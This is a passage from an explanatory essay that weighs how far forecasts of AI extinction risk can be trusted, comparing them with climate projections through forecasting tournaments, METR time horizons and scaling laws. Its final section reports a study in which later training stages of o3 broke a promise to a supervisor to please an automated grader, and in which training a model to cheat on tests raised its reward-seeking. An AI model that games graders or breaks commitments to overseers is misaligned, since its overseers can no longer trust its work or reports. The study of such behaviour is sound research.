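The highest average is more than 1,000 times the lowest. Freitas-Groff's overall range runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one combines the classes. He gives most weight to the species class and calls the exercise rough and non-academic. He also finds that most of the classes don't support odds of extinction above one half, though several suggest that extinction is too likely to dismiss. His estimates of the share of the world's resources AI might come to control are much higher, at 5% to 60%.

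The estimate for threatening inventions shows how little a clean record can prove. No invention has caused human extinction, but a count of zero doesn't mean that the risk is zero. Freitas-Groff used a standard formula for such cases, which adds half an extinction to the count and one extra trial to the total:

estimated risk = 0.5 ÷ (number of inventions + 1)

With 81 harmless inventions this gives 0.6%, and with 7 it gives about 6%, which are roughly the two ends of his range. The estimate therefore depends on how inventions are counted, such as whether all explosives are one invention or several. Because none of the inventions caused extinction, the estimate also comes entirely from the added half, as he acknowledges. Another common formula, which adds one extinction and two trials, nearly doubles both answers. Seven survivals are weak evidence in any case, since even if each invention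 carried a 48% risk of extinction, there would be about a 1% chance of surviving all seven.

The species class has a similar problem. About half of all species of large animals died out soon after people reached their part of the world. If people are the only relevant case, the risk is 50%. But chimpanzees and gorillas are clever too, and they haven't wiped out any species. Freitas-Groff therefore also divides the figure by the eight species of great ape, which gives 6%, and by about 450 species of primate, which gives 0.1%. He has to choose how clever an animal must be to count as a precedent for AI, and the extinction data can't settle that choice.

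These figures can replace the invented 1% in the alarm calculation, but only for some classes. Starting from the species class, an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 4.5 would raise the chance from 6.7% to 24%. Starting from known extinction threats or threatening inventions would count the alarm twice, because those classes include only dangers that have already alarmed someone or look as though they should have. Anyone who starts from one of those two classes has to ask whether the warning about AI is better supported than the warnings about the other dangers in that class.

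## How accurate are long-range forecasts in other fields, including AI?

People make forecasts decades ahead about many things besides disasters, including population size, the spread of weapons, the progress of computers, and AI itself. The accuracy of these forecasts helps show whether the success of the temperature forecasts is typical.

### Why it is hard to score old forecasts

The foundation Open Philanthropy uses forecasts when it makes grants. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), its researcher Luke Muehlhauser examined how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been, and found surprisingly little evidence on which to judge them.

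Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters expected automation to have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. A computer had beaten the world chess champion by then, but whether that makes the forecast right depends on whether playing chess well is enough to count as having a high IQ. Other forecasts for 2000 were clear enough to score. One from 1972 put carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million, which was 10 too high, and one from 1980 put the world's population at 6.35 billion, when it was about 6.1 billion. But clear forecasts tend to be about slow-changing things that people were already measuring, so scoring only those probably makes forecasters look better than they are.

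Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, which makes their records hard to judge. Getting half of one's predictions right is a terrible record for someone who claimed 90% confidence, though a fine one for someone who claimed 50%. Without a simple rival method for comparison, nobody can tell whether the forecasts were difficult. Anyone can build a nearly perfect record by predicting that the world's population will still be above 5 billion in ten years. Muehlhauser added that forecasters had little reason to try hard, since even the organisers of the best-known exercises never seem to have gone back to check the results. He commissioned a new study from researchers who had done a careful earlier one, and found that hard to learn from too.

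Climate forecasts are unusual among long-range forecasts because they avoid most of these problems. They give numbers and dates, many people measure the temperature, and "no change" is an obvious baseline to compare them against.

### Nuclear weapons and borders

Muehlhauser thought the psychologist Philip Tetlock had come closest to a proper test of long-range forecasting. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked people for forecasts up to 25 years ahead, and by 2022 he could score them. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) covers subjects that change slowly, because the researchers thought it far-fetched to expect anyone to name the US president 25 years in advance.

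Thirteen forecasters took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 possible nuclear powers would test a bomb and openly declare itself nuclear-armed within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible border changes and secessions. Fifteen of the 47 forecasters specialized in nuclear weapons, and nine of the 1997 group specialized in borders and civil wars. The rest were well-educated people from other fields.

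Tetlock and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The table gives the average scores, along with those of a forecaster who always predicted no change.

| Subject | Years ahead | "No change" | Non-experts | Experts |
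|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Forecasts on both subjects were less accurate at longer ranges, and errors grew 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Even at 25 years, though, the forecasts were better than guesswork. Under the skill formula used for the temperature projections, with "no change" as the baseline, the 25-year nuclear forecasts score about 0.58 for experts and 0.33 for non-experts, and the border forecasts score 0.35 for both groups. The temperature projections averaged 0.69. This comparison is rough because the nuclear and border scores measure errors in probabilities, while the temperature scores measure errors in warming.

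Expertise improved forecasts of which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not forecasts of border changes. Experts had given the countries that did acquire them within 25 years an average chance of 72%, compared with 52% from the other forecasters. The experts also gave lower chances to the countries that didn't, so they weren't simply more alarmed. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that building a bomb relies on well-understood science, while no comparable principles explain why borders change. If so, the nuclear experts had some of the same advantage as climate scientists.

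The evidence is thin, however. All the nuclear events in the study involved India, Pakistan or North Korea, so the experts' high scores for identifying danger come from very few cases. The forecasters also spent only roughly a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they posed easy questions in a calm period.

They also checked whether people understood how risk builds up over time. If the risk in each period is f and stays the same, the risk over T periods is:

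total risk = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A 1% risk of nuclear war each year means a 63% risk over a century, and a 10% risk every five years means a 41% risk over 25 years. Forecasters who gave at least 10% for the first five years mostly raised their figures by less than this for longer periods. The nuclear experts came closest to compounding the risk this way. Questions about the chance of a catastrophe "this century" are likely to produce the same mistake, so it may help to ask about a decade as well.

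### How well do people forecast technology?

Estimates of the accuracy of technology forecasts range from 14% to about 80%, largely because researchers have used different tests. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) examined 81 forecasts from the 1990s about what armies would have by 2020. The forecasts came from five sources, including an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each forecast from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true), and the average score was 0.76.

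By contrast, a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, which Kott and Perconti cite, found that only 14% of technology forecasts for more than ten years ahead were successful. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen close to the predicted date, within 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. Kott and Perconti required only that the technology exist somewhere by 2020, as a tested system, a product for sale or an experiment in the field. If someone predicted in 1995 that armies would have robot scouts in 2020, and the robots arrived in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success, but Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because the robots came more than seven and a half years early. The two results are compatible if forecasters are fairly good at predicting which technologies will arrive but bad at predicting their dates.

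The 0.76 is also hard to interpret because there is no simple baseline to compare it with. One of the 81 forecasts, made in 1996, was that a cruise missile would be stealthy, but the US Air Force already had one. Two other forecasts contradict each other. One author said that no aircraft would carry a laser weapon, while two others expected a laser able to shoot down planes. A general couldn't use an average of all the forecasts to decide which author to believe. Kott and Perconti consider it a more serious flaw that they scored what the writers had predicted but did not count the technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them.

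Their clearest result is that accuracy varied by subject. Forecasts about gathering and handling information, such as sensors and communications, averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. An earlier study by Richard Albright found the same pattern in forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of those on computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half of those in other fields. Albright argued that forecasters had a trend to extend, because computers had already been getting steadily cheaper and more powerful by 1967. A steady rise in carbon dioxide gave climate scientists a similar advantage.

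People who judge individual futurists often rely on anecdotes. In 2014, newspapers praised the accuracy of Isaac Asimov's 1964 predictions for that year, but Kott and Perconti knew of nobody who had scored them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, titled a 2022 essay *The track record of futurists seems … fine*. Any such verdict depends heavily on which futurists are sampled and how generously the judge reads vague predictions.

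### A tournament on human extinction

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock also works, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. It included questions about human extinction, which none of the studies above did. Some participants were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. Others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on earlier questions, mostly about politics and economics months or a few years ahead. From June to October they made forecasts, explained their reasons, argued in teams and revised their numbers.

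The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to award prizes, so they scored distant questions using *reciprocal scoring*, which rewarded the participants who best predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The table shows the median estimates for 2100, from an account that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. A catastrophe means that more than 10% of people die within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the population to below 5,000.

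| Threat | Who estimated | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Causes outside human control, such as asteroids | Superforecasters | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
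| All causes | Superforecasters | 9.05% | 1% |

Hadshar gives no separate figure for climate change. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill nearly everyone. The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was eight times the superforecasters'. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 is higher than both, but it covers more outcomes than extinction and a slightly longer period.

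Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that months of argument did not lead either side to materially change the other's views, even though both had incentives to share their best arguments.

Participants who did well at reciprocal scoring, which meant guessing others' forecasts, were less worried. In the top fifth, the superforecasters' median for extinction by AI was 0.088% and the experts' was 0.24%. Hadshar suggests giving these people more weight if guessing others' opinions goes with accuracy in general, but notes that the superforecasters did better only at guessing what other superforecasters thought. They are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so their success at this is weak evidence that they can predict human extinction.

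### Did accuracy go with any view of extinction?

By the middle of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions in an existential risk forecasting tournament. The institute's paper, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports that forecasters made two large mistakes in opposite directions.

The participants underestimated how fast AI would progress. Language models achieved scores on three standard tests that superforecasters had considered only 7% to 20% likely and experts 21% to 44% likely. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

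The participants also expected too much of new climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. Energy modellers had expected too little of solar panels, so forecasts about clean technology don't consistently err in one direction.

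In these examples, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters were less accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the recent trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, though it still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

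The institute had hoped to learn whose views on extinction deserved more trust, so it compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of the long-term risks. The correlations were close to zero, and none were statistically significant.

Forecasting skill may still matter for judging extinction risk, because thirty-eight questions give only a noisy measure of anyone's skill, and noise pushes a correlation towards zero. The AI questions were also closely linked, because a single surprise about language models settled most of them. More questions can be scored in 2030, including one on global temperature and one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance that he would say so at 1%, and experts put it at 9%.

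The results matter for one part of the disagreement, which is how soon very capable AI will arrive. A forecaster who thinks it is a long way off will see less danger from it this century, and the superforecasters were wrong about the speed of progress. Hadshar reports a follow-up survey in which the superforecasters who responded gave a median probability of 0.225% for extinction by AI by 2100. Their median rose to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. So even if the superforecasters became certain that such AI was coming by then, their estimate would still be a sixth of the experts'. Most of the disagreement is about what would happen after it arrived, which test scores don't measure.

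### AI progress since 2025

Forecasters went on underestimating AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these leaders expected within six months took six to eighteen months.

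Todd included his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

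The biggest miss was on unsolved mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7%. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that even the best human and AI forecasters put the chance for 2026 at 5% as late as that summer. He calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work well elsewhere seem to fail.

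Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected test scores to rise by equal steps. When a score is doubling, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large an advance as one from 10% to 20%, so a forecast that just adds another two points will be far too low. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes.

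Not everything went faster than expected. Like most forecasters, Todd expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and it hasn't. His forecast that the leading companies' revenue would reach $225 billion in 2026 may be too high.

Earlier predictions about AI often gave dates that were too early, such as the prediction of high-IQ machines by 2000. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades some of the most prominent public predictions, and by September four of the five it had settled were wrong. Those four were that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, that it would write 90% of code by 2025, that AI agents would join the workforce by 2025, and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Geoffrey Hinton, whose warnings about extinction now get much attention, made the prediction about radiologists.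 The correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. Five predictions chosen for their prominence can't show how accurate forecasters are in general, but they fit Todd's finding that the most prominent optimists were too early.

Marking predictions simply right or wrong ignores how close they were. If an event happens in 2026, forecasts of 2025 and 2054 are both marked wrong, though the first was far more useful.

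The evidence does not show that forecasters always underestimate AI. An earlier review of 64 questions that had resolved by July 2021, which Open Philanthropy mentions in a later analysis, found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected progress too soon. Todd's forecasts all come from one burst of rapid progress, so his many misses are closer to one large surprise than to many independent errors. Temperature forecasts have the same limitation, since they all concern one planet, but physics gives a reason to expect the warming to continue. Nobody has an equally good theory of how fast AI will improve, so forecasters rely mostly on trends, which can speed up or slow down.

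### From ordinary questions to rare disasters

Most of these records measure how well people do on questions that come up often and get a clear answer within a few years. They test, among other things, *calibration*, which is how well stated probabilities match what happens. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 30% of the events they give a 30% chance will happen.

Calibration is hard to check for small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 separate events a 1% chance each, when the true chance is 3%. The forecaster has underestimated the risk threefold, but there is still about a 19% chance that no more than one of the events happens, which would make the forecasts look fine. For extinction there are no 100 events. If humanity is still here in 2100, the evidence will favour the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3% by a factor of:

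(1 − 0.0038) ÷ (1 − 0.03) ≈ 1.03

That is almost nothing, and it would take another 74 years to get it.

Until a disaster happens, the scores also favor the forecasters who thought it least likely. Tetlock and colleagues asked their 1997 forecasters for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years. The experts on nuclear weapons gave 5% on average and the others 13%. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better. When Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores for an imaginary history in which nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the experts did worse than the others. The absence of nuclear war doesn't show that 5% was about right, either. Even if the true risk had been 5% every year, the world would have had a 28% chance of getting through 25 years without a nuclear war.

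They suggest a different scoring rule for such questions, which punishes people much more heavily for dismissing something that then happens:

log score = −ln(probability given to what actually happened)

Lower Brier and log scores are better. If a disaster occurs, a forecaster who gave it a 3% chance and one who gave it 0.38% get similar Brier scores, 0.94 and 0.99, but their log scores are further apart, at 3.5 and 5.6. Log scoring therefore gives forecasters a stronger reason not to round a small risk down to zero, though it can't help anyone judge them before the disaster.

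Anyone who uses a good record on ordinary questions as a reason to trust an estimate of extinction risk is therefore making three large assumptions. The first is that the forecaster's skill carries over to a kind of event they have never seen, with no feedback to correct mistakes. The second is that the causes that governed the ordinary events will also govern the rare one. A forecaster who does well by predicting that things will continue much as before, as the simple rules in the tournament did, will do badly when something breaks the pattern. The third is that the forecaster can tell a risk of 1 in 30 from one of 1 in 300. Tetlock's forecasters couldn't record the difference, because their scale went up in steps of 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero.

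There is some evidence that forecasting skill does not automatically carry over, even to questions that seem closely related. Alexander reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. Most warnings about AI are conditional in this way. The experts Alexander spoke to expected the systems to improve only gradually.

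The institute is now trying to study the problem with Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play it through many times to see how often each outcome occurs. Tetlock and colleagues had also recommended simulations, because history runs only once and nobody can tell from a single run how likely its events were. Researchers could use a game to learn which forecasters handle rare disasters well when the rules are known, but not how those forecasters would do with advanced AI, for which nobody knows the rules.

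## Does the case for AI catastrophe rest on evidence like that for global warming?

Climate forecasters could rely on the physics of infrared radiation, but nobody knows what rules advanced AI will follow. In 2021, Max Daniel of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and his critic Vaden Masrani argued over whether this makes AI merely harder to forecast or a different kind of problem. They were debating *longtermism*, the view that protecting the far future should be a leading moral priority. Daniel wrote that climate change and AI safety "differ in degree but not in kind". In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, Masrani (2021) restated this claim as a question: if climatologists can predict climate change, why can't longtermists predict superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people?

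### Laws and trends

Masrani argues that climate forecasts use physical laws, whereas AI forecasts use trends, which can stop at any time. Astronomers can predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061 because the laws of physics hold everywhere and always. Daniel had suggested asking when a computer as powerful as a brain would become affordable if the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling regularly, as Moore's law describes. Masrani replied that Moore's law is only a trend and that nothing guarantees it will continue.

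Masrani also relies on the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. He illustrates the second premise with a story from another philosopher, Alasdair MacIntyre. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. When a friend asks what a wheel is, he has to describe one, and in doing so he invents it.

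The difference between laws and trends explains much of the success of the early temperature forecasts, but it doesn't separate the two subjects as neatly as Masrani suggests. Forecasting the temperature in 2100 requires forecasting emissions, and those depend on inventions such as cheap solar panels, which most energy modellers failed to foresee. By Popper's reasoning, nobody can predict the temperature in 2100 either, only what it will be for a given amount of greenhouse gas. Popper accepted such conditional predictions. Many warnings about AI are conditional too, so it matters more whether AI researchers reliably know which conditions lead to which outcomes.

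The story of the wheel also proves less than it seems to, because people can often predict what an invention will do without knowing how it will work. Some forecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad without having to build the system first. Masrani called the prediction "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" completely nonsensical. That judgment looks rash now that AI has solved a famous open problem in mathematics, although people still disagree about what would count as AGI.

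Masrani's other evidence also looks weaker now. He quotes Philip Tetlock's remark that nobody can forecast geopolitics ten years ahead beyond the obvious, but Tetlock later found some skill even at 25 years, at least on slow-moving subjects. In an appendix, Masrani follows the statistician Nate Silver in doubting complex climate models, and he considers many forecasts for 80 or 100 years ahead practically meaningless. He defends only modest claims, such as that more greenhouse gas will cause more warming. He concedes too much to the skeptics, because the old projections mostly got the amount of warming about right, as well as the direction.

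### Can anyone put a number on extinction?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction by AI.

The inductive way to estimate a risk is to count past cases, as a car insurer does. Narayanan and Kapoor say that extinction by AI has no reference class. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps us predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Unlike Masrani, they think the usefulness of past cases is a matter of degree. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to future ones, past car accidents are a good guide, and past political crises are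 a rough guide. They think past cases are a far worse guide to extinction by AI than to any of these.

The deductive way is to calculate the risk from a theory, which scientists can do for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide. Together these give a probability for a disaster that no one has ever recorded. Some researchers have estimated the computing power AI would need by comparing machines with the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider their assumptions much shakier than those for asteroids, and the comparison doesn't cover whether people would keep control of AI.

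That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by AI at 12% or more, while another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

Track records can't show whose judgement to trust, because mistakes about tiny risks hardly affect a forecaster's score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the number of forecasts needed to expose the cautious one is roughly:

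log score: 1 ÷ 0.01⁴ = 100 million

Brier score: 1 ÷ 0.01⁶ = 1 trillion

A forecaster could overstate one-in-a-million risks by a factor of 10,000 and nobody would ever notice. But the log score penalizes anyone who dismisses an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to err on the high side.

This is a strong case against treating 3% or 10% as a measurement, but a weaker one against worrying. One reader pointed out in a comment under the essay that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and if nobody can estimate that risk, their claim also needs some other support.

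Davila Montenegro (2026) argues in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* that researchers who have no historical frequency to work from can still study mechanisms, test components and ask experts, as long as they state their assumptions and say what would change their minds. This answers another part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, though they could reply that it produces evidence but not a probability. The same is true of climate change, however. Forecasters can use physics to predict the temperature, but their estimates of the existential risk from warming are judgements, as they are for AI.

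A second reader thought that climate modellers have a clear picture of what happens if nobody tries to reduce the risk, and that AI forecasters don't. A company can burn coal without any thought for the climate, but making an AI system do what its users want is part of making a good product. Safety work therefore overlaps with ordinary development, so it is hard to say what "no safety work" would mean. The reader's conclusion that probabilities of AI catastrophe are useless goes too far, since a forecaster can ask what will happen if companies carry on as they do now. Climate researchers also had great trouble with their own baseline, as the long dispute over RCP8.5 shows.

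### Two chains of argument

Neither field can measure the final outcome, so it makes more sense to compare the steps that lead to it. Each step in the table has some evidence of its own, but each argument also needs a reason to think that one step leads to the next.

| Link | What people can measure | What connects it to the next link |
|---|---|---|
| **Climate:** emissions | Fuel burnt, carbon dioxide in the air | Laboratory measurements of how gases absorb infrared radiation |
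| Forcing | Gas levels, energy entering and leaving the Earth | Physical models, tested against decades of temperatures |
| Warming | Air and ocean temperatures | Studies of harvests, floods, deaths and incomes, which often disagree |
| Harm | Deaths and losses so far | |
| **AI:** computing power | Chips, electricity use | Curves fitted to the performance of earlier models |
| Capability | Test scores, length of tasks completed | Experiments on what training teaches |
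| Harmful aims or misuse | Behaviour in tests, security incidents | Reviews of safeguards, expert judgement |
| Loss of control | Small breaches so far | Arguments and scenarios |
| Catastrophe | Nothing yet | |

The two cases start from similar evidence. Analysts can measure the electricity that data centres use, just as they can measure the coal that power stations burn, and in both cases future use depends on money and politics. Davila Montenegro cites an International Energy Agency projection that data centres, including those not used for AI, would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 415 in 2024.

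### From computing power to capability

The nearest thing AI has to the formula for carbon dioxide's forcing is a *scaling law*. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and measured how badly each one predicted the next word of a text. The error fell smoothly as they used more computing power, over more than seven orders of magnitude:

error ∝ (computing power)^−0.05

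Ten times the computing power multiplies the error by 10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89, an improvement of about 11%. This formula doesn't fit clearly into either of Masrani's categories, laws and trends. Like a law, it is a conditional statement about cause and effect and doesn't depend on the date. But Kaplan and colleagues found the exponent by fitting a curve, so there is less reason to trust it far beyond the models they tested. The formula also predicts only how well a model guesses the next word. It doesn't predict which new abilities will come with the improvement, and those abilities are what people fear.

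METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, tries to measure those abilities more directly. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and measured how each model's success rate fell as the tasks got longer. A model's *50% time horizon* is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). This doesn't mean that the model can work alone for that long, or that it would do as well at other kinds of work.

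The horizon has grown exponentially, but not at a constant rate. METR first estimated that it doubled every seven months, and later put the figure at about four:

growth per year = 2^(12 ÷ months to double)

Doubling every seven months multiplies the time horizon by 3.3 a year, and doubling every four months multiplies it by 8. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would have to double a little over five times to reach a full working month, or about 167 hours. That would take three years at the older rate and about 20 months at the newer one. Masrani was right that trends change, though this one sped up instead of stopping. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) puts the recent growth at tenfold a year. It predicts that growth will slow again once companies are spending a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from scores on its work.

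The reliability of the measurements is a separate problem. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and one plausible kind of error would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler noted that the doubling time could also be wrong if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which couldn't be checked with the available data.

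A deeper difficulty is that AI capability has no unit. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has equal steps like this. A rise from 40% to 50% on a test might reflect a small gain in capability or an enormous one. He notes that if time horizons measured capability in equal steps, the advance from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be greater than all the progress before it. He thinks current scores can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. If he is right, "AI progress is accelerating" is a much vaguer claim than "warming is accelerating".

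AI can also perform very differently in tests and at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared an extrapolation of METR's measure with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own use of AI. The extrapolation implied that in September 2026, AI would complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies task lengths of about 12 and 9 minutes at work. The comparison may exaggerate the gap, since the 26.7 hours came from converting another index and real work includes some tasks that nobody could complete. But it is hard to explain a factor of 100 entirely this way, and the early climate forecasts would have failed if laboratory results had differed from the atmosphere by a similar factor.

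METR has been moving towards less tidy tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. By contrast, when METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, the model did too well for the tasks to show the limits of its abilities. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the title of METR's November update that the relevant capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

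Forecasts built on such measurements can change abruptly. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that, before 2029, an AI company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Within a week, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, all thought AI researchers would probably reach that level in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Changing a forecast in response to evidence is sensible. But the IPCC's best estimate of climate sensitivity in 2021 was 3°C, the same as that of Charney's panel in 1979, so climate scientists had firmer evidence for their forecasts.

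Other researchers can't fully check the estimate that prompted the change. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Critics of the temperature projections, by contrast, could download the data and code.

### Harmful aims and misuse

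A very capable system is not necessarily dangerous, so the argument for catastrophe also needs a reason to expect harmful behaviour. People most often argue that training may teach a model something other than what its developers intend. This is difficult to test, since a model that behaves honestly because its developers want honesty looks exactly like one that does so because honesty earns a high score.

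Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell whether a model follows its developers' wishes or the grader, the automated process that scores its work. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described the grader as rewarding completed tasks and OpenAI's leadership as preferring honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The copy that believes the developers value honesty should keep its promise more often than the other copy if the model follows its developers' wishes, and less often if it follows the grader.

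They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version followed the grader much more closely, and an average over 14 coding tests also rose during training. In another experiment, training a different model to cheat on tests raised its sensitivity to the grader's supposed preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

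The experiment by Højmark and colleagues is the closest that research on AI's aims has come to the laboratory work behind climate science, because they changed one cause and measured the effect. But nobody knows whether a result from one training run of o3 holds for other models, or for models that have had safety training, whereas carbon dioxide absorbs the same radiation in a flask as in the sky. The size of the effect also varied from test to test.

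There is reason to expect the same effect in other models, because pleasing the grader earns high scores in many settings. Højmark and colleagues therefore expect further reinforcement learning to make models more likely to discover this strategy and rely on it. Other researchers can check this prediction as new models appear, although it lacks the dates and numbers that the old temperature forecasts included.

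Seeking a high score is also different from seeking to harm anyone. Højmark and colleagues worry about what a reward-seeking model would do when it isn't being graded, or when it could take control of the grading, but they did not measure either.

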